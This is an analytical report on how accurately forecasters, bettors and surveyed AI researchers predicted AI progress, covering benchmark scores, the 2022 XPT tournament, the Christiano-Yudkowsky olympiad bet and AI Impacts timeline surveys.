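Metaculus closed the MATH question for 2025 on 29 June 2025 and still listed it as awaiting resolution that October. The corresponding MMLU question, *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (Metaculus, 2022), was also awaiting resolution in November.

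The later forecasts for MMLU were close. In July 2022 the Metaculus crowd expected a score of 88% by June 2024, and by August 2023 its median forecast for that date had risen to 90.2%. The website There's An AI For That lists 90.4% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. For 2025, the crowd predicted 93% in 2022. The highest score on the site's list from the first half of 2025 is 90.2%, for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but the list covers only 22 models and relies on developers' own figures, so it could easily have missed a higher score.

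By about the end of 2023, MMLU was no longer a useful measure of the best models. Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% that December, slightly above the 89.8% that the benchmark's makers had estimated for human experts, and GPT-4.1 scored almost the same sixteen months later. Differences of a point or two between models also meant little. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) said that developers were using non-standard prompts that made their scores hard to compare, citing Google's Gemini announcement as an example.

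MATH remained a useful benchmark for about a year longer than MMLU. Once o1 had reached 95%, there was little room left for improvement, and researchers moved on to harder competition problems.

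## The 2022 tournament and the mathematics olympiad gold medal

In the Hypermind contest, a paid crowd made forecasts about a handful of benchmarks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies methods of prediction, ran a much larger tournament called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Superforecasters and subject experts debated questions about AI with each other for four months before settling on their answers. The tournament ran from June to the end of October, closing a month before ChatGPT appeared.

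About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters. The rest were experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) in general. Teams discussed the questions in writing and then summarised their arguments. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with FRI, the incentives favoured both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

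FRI wanted to know whether people with opposing views on catastrophe could change each other's minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts were the more pessimistic group, especially about AI, and that neither group changed the other's views much. FRI also hoped that the short-run questions would indicate whose long-run forecasts to trust. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025.

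### The AI forecasts

Four of those questions were about AI capabilities. Three asked about scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension with long passages), and the fourth asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome. For the three benchmarks, this is presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one. The last two columns convert the probabilities into bits of surprise.

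| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts (bits) | Superforecasters (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.5 | 5.4 |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters missed by more each time. If the outcomes were independent, the bits in each column would add up to about 9 for the experts and 15 for the superforecasters, meaning the experts' forecasts gave this set of results about 65 times the probability. But a model that reasons better will probably do better on all four, so the experts' true advantage was smaller.

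The experts in the table are AI specialists, and there may have been so few of them that one or two optimists could change the result. Hadshar counted only five or six on the tournament's questions about computing power and five to nine on its questions about when advanced AI would arrive.

Steinhardt noticed that in the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, barely above Minerva's 50.3%. They later raised their forecasts, but the final numbers were still too low, even though at least one participant had read about the failed Hypermind forecasts and cited them to the others as a warning.

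### The other resolved questions

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, although the AI experts look clearly more accurate on these four questions alone. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant.

Part of the reason is that both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, where they expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

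In both AI and climate, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Perhaps specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field, and AI happened to be the one where optimism was justified. If so, the AI experts' better scores are weaker evidence of insight than they appear.

FRI also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. The median of all their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation.

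This is less embarrassing than it sounds, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change does very well on rare disasters except in years when one happens. The participants also did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

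The correlations between accuracy on the short-run questions and views on long-term risk were all close to zero, so the results don't show that the people most worried about AI are better or worse forecasters. A more direct test will come in 2030, the first deadline for a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he will say so by then, and the AI experts gave 9%.

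Another reason to be wary of the long-run numbers is that some respondents contradicted themselves. A survey after the tournament defined transformative AI as world output exceeding its previous peak by more than 15% in a year. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 3.8% to transformative AI by 2070, then 3% to the same rise in output by 2100, though an event can't be less likely by a later date. The experts' medians were inconsistent in the same way, at 16% and 10%. If every respondent had answered consistently, the medians would have been consistent too.

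### The cost of training

The tournament also asked how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives the superforecasters' median for 2024 as $35 million. Planned Obsolescence reports that both groups expected between $100 million and $180 million for 2030.

People who forecast low spending generally estimated the current cost and multiplied it by a modest amount. Teams arguing for low forecasts said that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that large companies were cutting costs, and that a shortage of data would limit language models before a shortage of money did. People who forecast higher spending started from what companies could afford, or from the cost of past mega-projects, and assumed AI spending would climb quickly towards those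 levels.

Cotra had reasoned the second way in 2020, when she forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025. In 2022 she became somewhat less confident because technology companies had lost much of their market value, but in 2023 she again called such a run probable.

The 2024 forecast failed quickly. By 2023 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, had estimated that the most expensive training run to date, GPT-4's, cost more than $35 million, though less than a tenth of Cotra's $1 billion. OpenAI had finished the model's main training before the tournament closed, but *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* points out that nobody outside the company knew what it was spending at the time.

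The 2030 forecast of $180 million also looked likely to be too low. The cost was already above $35 million, so it had to rise about fivefold at most to pass the forecast, with seven years to go. Hadshar cites an analysis in which the largest runs doubled about every six months, and at that rate a fivefold rise takes 14 months. Even doubling every two years would be enough in under five years. Companies seldom publish the cost of a single run, so the expert panel provided for in the tournament's rules may have to decide the outcome.

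Discussion seems to have made this forecast worse. A reader of the Planned Obsolescence essay found that the experts had begun with much higher figures than the superforecasters, then lowered them after the teams talked. The superforecasters raised theirs, but by less. Some participants also used price data so old that they unknowingly predicted computing would cost more in the future than it already did.

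These errors matter because forecasts of advanced AI depend partly on forecasts of spending. Cotra built a model to estimate when developers will be able to afford enough computing power for AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution. Her own median date for such AI was 2040. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives about 2090. The largest cause of the difference was the forecast of spending growth. Cotra expected spending to double every 2.5 years, while the superforecasters expected it to double every 8.4 years.

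### The olympiad bet

The IMO is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants have two four-and-a-half-hour sessions to solve six problems worth 7 points each. The olympiad requires full proofs, whereas MATH checks only the final answer.

The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025. This was their worst forecast in the table, but hardly anyone who gave a probability thought it was likely. Two of the other forecasts come from a bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researchers who have argued for years about how abruptly AI will advance. They discussed the question in November 2021, and Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) set out the terms.

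Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at one of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16% because Yudkowsky didn't revise it. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

| Forecast of an AI gold by 2025 | Date | Probability | Bits of surprise |
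|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | 2.3% | 5.4 |
| Christiano | November 2021 | 8% | 3.6 |
| Metaculus crowd | November 2021 | about 8% | 3.6 |
| XPT experts | October 2022 | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | 16% | 2.6 |

A commenter on Christiano's post thought that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would agree with him. The tournament's experts gave a figure very close to his, though under slightly different conditions, which suggests he was right.

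Metaculus's figures came from a question whose median date was then 2039. A later copy of Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), with 286 forecasters, gives a median of June 2026, with half the probability between March 2025 and June 2028. The question requires an open-source AI, as did the IMO Grand Challenge, the public contest whose rules the bet borrowed. But Yudkowsky dismissed that condition as a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and bet on the technical ability alone.

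### The dispute behind the bet

Christiano expects AI to transform the world through a long series of mostly small improvements, with investment and economic growth rising visibly along the way. Yudkowsky thinks larger and more sudden advances are likely, and that the future is hard to predict. The two had discussed many examples. In a conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, published as a transcript, Christiano said that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump made by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. In another conversation, Yudkowsky suggested to Christiano that EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games, would falsify Christiano's view of modern AI if the reports about it were true.

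Past cases can't settle much between Yudkowsky and Christiano, because each already has an explanation for them. They found it very hard to agree on a future test, and the olympiad was the best they could find. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years before the end of the world, and a single training run costing $10 trillion. Christiano replied that he didn't expect the $10 trillion run either, at least not before the dangers of AI had reached a crisis.

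A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, thought that Christiano had the relationship between his two probabilities wrong. Some olympiad problems are hard for people but easy for a program that can do long algebraic calculations, and the jury doesn't exclude them if the calculations would take a good contestant more than a few hours. In 2015, the easiest five problems included two such geometry problems, an equation in whole numbers and a functional equation. A specialised program might have scored 35 points that year without being able to solve the hardest problem. The AI had four attempts, so it needed only one favourable set of problems.

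### From silver to gold

AI did reach gold-medal level in geometry early. By April 2024 a combination of AI systems had solved 27 of 30 past olympiad geometry problems, compared with 25.9 for a typical gold medallist. That July, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the year's six olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The programs also took two to three days instead of the allotted hours, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*.

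Christiano had said beforehand that a silver medal would not count in Yudkowsky's favor, because he thought silver was much more likely than gold and put the chance of bronze or silver at perhaps 20%. Others did take silver as a sign that gold might follow. On Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, the price of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at about 69% after the announcement.

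Just before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* reported that no AI had yet reached the gold-medal standard. On 19 July an OpenAI researcher, Alexander Wei, announced that an experimental model had reached it. Two days later Google DeepMind (2025) announced the same result for an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think model. Both models solved five problems and scored 35 points out of 42. Of the 630 human contestants, 67 won gold and five had perfect scores.

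The two results had different graders. The IMO's coordinators marked Google's solutions, and its president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. OpenAI didn't enter, as Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) explains, but ran its model on the problems under the contestants' conditions, with no internet or other tools. Former olympiad medallists marked the proofs, according to MWN Lifestyle. In comments that Willison reproduces, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said pointedly that his company had waited to announce its result because the IMO had asked AI laboratories to hold theirs until independent experts had verified them.

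Google's certified result is stronger evidence than OpenAI's and would have settled the question on its own. Both results were more impressive than the 2024 silver because the models read the problems and wrote the proofs in ordinary language, within the time limit. Google's model was general-purpose, according to The Express Tribune, whereas the 2024 systems were specialised for mathematics. So the commenter's worry that a narrow program would win on an easy set of problems didn't come true.

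Manifold's price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and the market later resolved to yes, with Christiano's agreement. There had been some confusion about whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year, but the results made this irrelevant. Christiano had also worried that a company that waited too long after the contest could adjust its system to suit the problems, but OpenAI reported its results within days.

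The Metaculus question needs separate treatment because neither winning model was open source. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that anyone can download (Willison 2025, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*). Its developers say it also reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems. The problems had been public for four months by then, so this was a weaker test than sitting the exam in July.

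In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, said that their models had solved all six of that year's problems, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). In a statement also quoted in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, Xiaohongshu said that no language model had previously achieved a perfect score under the IMO's official judging. This implies that its own result was officially judged, but a company's announcement is weaker evidence than the confirmation Dolinar gave Google in 2025. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

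### What one bet can show

Christiano calculated in advance how much evidence each outcome of the bet would provide. Yudkowsky gave a gold medal a probability of 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so a gold is log₂(16/8) = 1 bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor. If no AI had won gold by 2025, Christiano would have had log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, in his favor. The amounts differ because both men expected no gold, so that outcome would have been only weak evidence for one forecast over the other.

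One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so someone who had thought the two equally reliable would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, if this were the only evidence. Seven such wins in a row, on independent questions, would move the odds from even to more than 100 to 1. Even two to one may be too much. After a commenter objected that neither man had put much work into the question, Christiano moved the calculation to a footnote and agreed that it would be reasonable to change one's mind very little. Another commenter had put the chance of gold at 30%, which he admitted was just an intuition, and on this scoring he beat Yudkowsky by nearly as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano.

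Christiano also said that if he lost, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. He reasoned that an early gold would suggest that progress depends on whether someone makes a serious engineering effort, and not on models gradually getting larger. By the reasoning he gave in advance, the result counts against gradual progress.

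The way AI won the medal should probably soften that conclusion. AI went from silver to gold to claims of a perfect score in three consecutive summers, which looks fairly gradual. The gold also came from a general-purpose language model rather than a project devoted to proofs. Christiano had said he would change his view less if the winner couldn't solve the hardest problems, and each of the 2025 models left one of the six problems unsolved.

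More fundamentally, the bet was about a date and did not directly test whether progress is steady or sudden. An AI could have won gold by 2025 through steady progress that was faster than Christiano expected. It could also have missed gold in a world of sudden leaps if none of them were in mathematics. Christiano conceded most of this when he made the bet, writing that there was almost no trend in olympiad results to extrapolate and that theorem proving had attracted too little investment to test his claim that progress is continuous in crowded fields.

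A bet on whether the world economy will double over some four-year period before AI transforms everything would test that claim much better, and Christiano was willing to make one. But Yudkowsky could not collect until the transformation was so close that there was no longer time for a four-year doubling, and Christiano admitted that it was "kind of unsatisfying" not to pay out until right before the end.

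## Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers in general four times, in work led by Katja Grace. Contests and bets, by contrast, mostly attract people who already like forecasting. AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach who has recently published at certain leading venues. Until 2022 these were the conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and since then they have been six conferences and journals. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the questions have stayed almost entirely the same.

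The best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The table gives the year by which the researchers collectively saw a 50% chance of HLMI. The dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years away |
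|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, a somewhat smaller share than in 2016. In December 2024, 10% took part (2,052 of 19,874). The table counts only the 1,580 who remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts didn't publish the 2024 results until September 2026.

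### How three numbers become a date

AI Impacts asks for dates in two ways and assigns each respondent to one of them at random. In the fixed-years version, a respondent gives the probability that HLMI will exist in, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years. In the fixed-probabilities version, she says in how many years she expects the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both versions produce three pairs of a year and a probability, as do the questions about narrower milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel.

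Analysts then fit a curve to each person's three answers. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 70. Gamma distributions are a standard family of curves defined by two numbers, shape and scale. The one with a shape of 2 and a scale of 18 years matches these answers to within a percentage point. Analysts can also use it to estimate probabilities the researcher didn't state, such as about 30% within 20 years.

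The last step is to combine the curves. In 2016 Grace and her colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each year and took the year in which that average reached 50% as the group's date. If three researchers give HLMI a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance of arriving by 2050, the average is 50% and the group's date is 2050. If the most sceptical of them goes up to 40%, the average becomes 60% and the group's date moves earlier, even though the middle estimate is still 50%.

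Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, preferred to use the median shape and median scale, which makes the result less sensitive to extreme answers. Applied to the 2016 answers, their method gives 2058 instead of 2061. The difference is small, but Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting and combining the curves require judgement. For instance, the gamma curve assumes that HLMI is certain to arrive eventually, so it misrepresents the views of anyone who thinks it may never arrive.

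### Scoring the milestones

Nobody can yet score the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and early evidence about them will be weak. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. If HLMI hasn't arrived by then, that outcome will carry only 0.15 bits of surprise, because the researchers gave it a 90% chance. The narrower milestones are a better test because some of them have already happened.

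Cotra and Piper judged in Planned Obsolescence that the 2016 respondents were reasonably well calibrated on milestones overall, but had underestimated progress in language and programming and overestimated it in games and robotics. Because errors in opposite directions can cancel out, the overall calibration hid how little the respondents knew about which fields were about to advance.

The pattern also means that these researchers weren't simply too cautious about AI. HLMI requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, so if robotics is the slowest field, it will largely determine when HLMI arrives. Researchers expected AI to write essays later than it did, but this doesn't prove that their HLMI forecasts are also too late.

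Forecasts in the mid-2022 survey failed more clearly. The researchers expected it to take years before AI could write an essay for a high-school history class, or beat an expert at answering open-ended factual questions that are easy to look up on Google. Cotra and Piper judged that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months, and added that GPT-4 did well even in college classes.

Suppose, for illustration, that the group's median for the history essay had been five years. A gamma curve with that median and the shape in the earlier example gives under a 2% chance of success within seven months, roughly the time from the survey to GPT-4's release, so success would be a surprise of almost 6 bits. A gamma curve with the same median that rises faster at the start gives about 8%, or 3.7 bits. Either would be a bad miss, but any exact figure depends heavily on the choice of curve, because a respondent's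 three numbers give little information about what she expected in the first few months.

Cotra and Piper also judged for themselves whether the milestones had been met, and the milestones leave room for disagreement. "Better than an expert" doesn't specify which expert, and GPT-4 could write a competent essay but also invented facts and did badly in AP English. A strict grader might therefore have dated the essay milestone later, though hardly by enough to make a forecast of several years accurate.

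Some of the error probably came from researchers not knowing what the best language models could already do, as with Bill Gates's AP Biology challenge that same summer. The milestone questions are about when a task becomes feasible, so if ChatGPT could write the history essay in November, its underlying model could probably come very close during the survey.

In the 2023 survey, researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able, without human help, to build a payment-processing site from scratch, produce a song that listeners couldn't distinguish from a new one by a popular musician, and download and fine-tune a language model. Success at one of these tasks in 2025 or 2026 would not be strong evidence against the forecasts, since a 50% chance by 2028 includes a substantial chance of success before then.

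The researchers expected mathematics to take much longer. VentureBeat reports forecasts of 22 years (2045) for proving theorems that top journals would publish, and 27 years (2050) for solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Less than two years after the survey, general-purpose models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Research is a different task from solving contest problems in a few hours, but the 2045 forecast now looks far too late.

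### Whether GPT-4 brought the dates forward

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved only two years earlier. Over the next fourteen months, which included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it moved twelve years earlier, or thirteen in accounts that give the 2022 survey's forecast as 2060. AI Impacts reported that the expected time to human-level performance fell by one to five decades, depending on the question.

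In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues invited all 2,652 researchers with papers at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences to take a survey, and about 20% responded. The 296 respondents with usable forecasts gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The same analysis of the 2016 survey's responses gave 2058.

The new respondents were also given an easier target. Machines only had to do 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them, whereas HLMI covers every task. If opinion hadn't changed since 2016, the easier target should have had an earlier date, so the new respondents were, if anything, slightly more sceptical than those in 2016.

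Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. As a group, these respondents had moved their date for HLMI from 2062 to 2076. The change isn't statistically significant with so few people, but it gives no sign that they had come to expect HLMI sooner.

However, forecasts on narrower questions were already changing. The predicted date for an AI-written New York Times bestseller moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may reflect advances in language processing. Researchers had apparently noticed that language models were improving, but didn't yet think this had much bearing on HLMI.

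The timing fits the idea that the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 changed researchers' minds, but GPT-4's effect can't be separated from ChatGPT's because both came out between the same two surveys. AI Impacts also expanded its pool from two venues to six in 2023, so some of the change could come from surveying different people. It says the wider pool gave similar answers about existential risk, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the expansion left the forecast dates unaffected. The twelve-year shift came in fourteen months, after six years of near stability, so it probably mostly reflects a real change in researchers' views.

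GPT-4 can't fully explain the shift, because the date moved another five years earlier by December 2024. Forecasters who make full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should revise their forecasts now. Their revisions should therefore go in both directions over time. The AI Impacts dates have moved earlier all three times. If each direction were equally likely, this would happen by chance one time in eight, so it is only weak evidence that researchers have been slow to adjust.

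The new dates also look less radical beside the surveys from before 2016 than beside the 2016 figure. Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 surveys on human-level AI, the first from 1972. Most of the surveys' combined forecasts fell between 2035 and 2050, and they became later only from 2016 onwards. The most recent date, 2042, is well inside that older range.

### Wording and the automation of all jobs

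The date a researcher gives depends heavily on how the question is worded. Zhang and colleagues found that people given the fixed-probabilities version gave times 57% shorter than those given the fixed-years version. If the fixed-years group said human-level AI was 50 years away, the fixed-probabilities group would say about 21. Respondents probably treat the numbers in the question as a guide to what a normal answer looks like. Someone asked about 10, 20 and 50 years may want to give a low probability for 10 years.

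Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, put the effect of such framing at ten to fifteen years within a single definition. (Language models drafted most of this report for the RAND Corporation, and its staff directed and checked the work.)

AI Impacts replies that it knows about the problem, which is why it uses both versions of the question in every survey and reports the difference between them. This is a good defence of the trend, because wording that stays the same can't easily explain why the answers changed between 2022 and 2023. It is a much weaker defence of the dates themselves, because averaging two answers that differ by decades doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

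The gap is even larger for a question about jobs. AI Impacts also asks when every occupation will be fully automatable, and in December 2024 the combined answer was 2098, 56 years after the date for HLMI. In 2023 the gap was 69 years, and in 2022 it was over a century.

These answers are very hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people in 2042, they can also do every occupation then.

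Sarma and colleagues say the date is later because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But under the definition that VentureBeat quotes, an occupation counts as automatable once machines can do it better and more cheaply, whether or not any employer has adopted them. Some respondents may still have been thinking about adoption. Others may have pictured a particular job, such as surgeon or priest, and found it harder to imagine a machine doing that than doing "every task" in the abstract. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey are also unsure about the size of the gap, and say that differences in definition and wording may account for part of it.

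AI Impacts sends most questions to only a fraction of the respondents, so many probably never had to compare the two answers. Whatever the cause, anyone who quotes 2042 as the date when AI researchers expect machines to surpass people is choosing the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question. The other answer is close to the end of the century.

### Who answers

AI Impacts doesn't select its survey respondents for forecasting skill, and publishing a paper at NeurIPS is no evidence of that skill. Respondents spend about 15 minutes on the whole survey, while participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament had four months and could argue with one another.

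AI Impacts concedes that the forecasts aren't very reliable and calls them "rough estimates". It argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than policymakers' unstated assumptions. That is reasonable, but it is a better argument for surveying researchers than for believing their forecasts.

More forecasting skill might not have made the researchers' predictions more accurate. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters did worse than the AI experts on all four questions about AI capabilities. Panels assembled for forecasting also don't necessarily give earlier dates than the surveys. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in 2026 put artificial general intelligence at 2050, under a different definition and assuming that it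 arrives this century.

A more common complaint is that few people respond. If enthusiasts are more likely to respond than sceptics, the forecast dates will be too early. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by paying respondents, sending reminders and keeping the invitation vague. In 2023 it described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. AI Impacts also cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%.

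The paper's best evidence against a serious bias in who responded comes from people who said they had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about AI, yet their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as everyone else's. This check covers only estimates of risk, so the respondents' forecasts of when AI will reach particular capabilities could still be unrepresentative.

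One known bias affects the dates. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond in 2023, and they expected HLMI sooner. Zhang and colleagues had found the same difference in 2019, when researchers educated in Asia gave times 49% shorter than those educated in North America. A fully representative sample would therefore have given an earlier date, though only slightly, because the shortfall is small. Critics who suspect that enthusiasts were more likely to respond would predict a later date.

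The most important people missing from the survey may be those at the leading AI companies. AI Impacts thinks its survey underrepresents them because these companies publish less and less at the venues where it finds names. Their employees also see new models first. OpenAI had the basic version of GPT-4 about half a year before the public did, and a survey of published authors in that period would have reached very few people who had used it.

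## Forecasts made one year ahead, 2023 to 2026

Forecasts for the next year or two are much easier to check than the date researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and there are now enough to show which kinds people tend to get wrong.

### Metaculus's record to mid-2023

In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus, with prize money for forecasters. The forecast horizons ranged from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers, and Open Philanthropy (2023) published an analysis of the crowd's forecasts at the time each question closed.

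The crowd did only a little better than chance, which here means spreading probability evenly over the range of possible answers. An even spread earns a log score of zero, and a forecast scores higher if it puts more probability near the true answer. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. The average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. The questions may have been unusually hard, or the forecasters may have put in less effort.

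The forecasts showed no bias overall, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The crowd expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. It also overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but by so little that the error could be due to chance.

Open Philanthropy's analyst was rightly wary of concluding that AI improves at tests faster than people expect and affects the world more slowly. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The publication questions often covered only about six months, a period so short that conference deadlines can matter more than the growth of the field. Both measures are weak evidence of what AI can do. Most of the questions also came due before the release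 of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after.

The forecasts that were too optimistic were also overconfident. When a result fell below the crowd's median, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. With calibrated forecasts, four times as many results would be expected between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

Accuracy did not fall on questions with longer to run or improve on questions with more forecasters. An earlier Metaculus series, whose forecasters were a mix of the site's best and AI safety experts, averaged 1.77 on its 11 numerical questions. This may mean the choice of forecasters matters more than their number, but the questions also differed.

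### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 about what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with the organisers. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Of the 73% who claimed some experience in AI, four-fifths had five years or less.

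*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that half of the respondents to the AI Digest survey expected machines to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed that December gave 2042, although their definition also covered physical tasks. Three-quarters of the AI Digest respondents saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

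The survey covered five benchmarks. RE-Bench, made by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. A score of 0 means no improvement on the code supplied, and a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution. Cybench contains computer-security contest problems, OSWorld contains everyday computer tasks, and FrontierMath contains extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check.

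| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good compared with the Hypermind crowd's first MATH forecast. Epoch AI judged the median forecast basically right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, fairly close on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified, and clearly wrong only on Cybench. It based that judgement on an OSWorld result of 66.3%, which was later corrected. Against the corrected figure, the OSWorld forecast was nearly 13 points too low.

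Some of the outcomes are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench score comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and newer models from OpenAI or Anthropic might have scored higher. Most of OSWorld's tasks changed in July 2025, so the 24.5% and 72.6% scores come from different versions of the test.

### Cybench and SWE-bench Verified

Only a few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. Epoch AI found two likely mistakes in their explanations. Some respondents focused on how hard the tasks were instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well on Cybench might be useful to criminals and would attract scrutiny, but the companies published them anyway.

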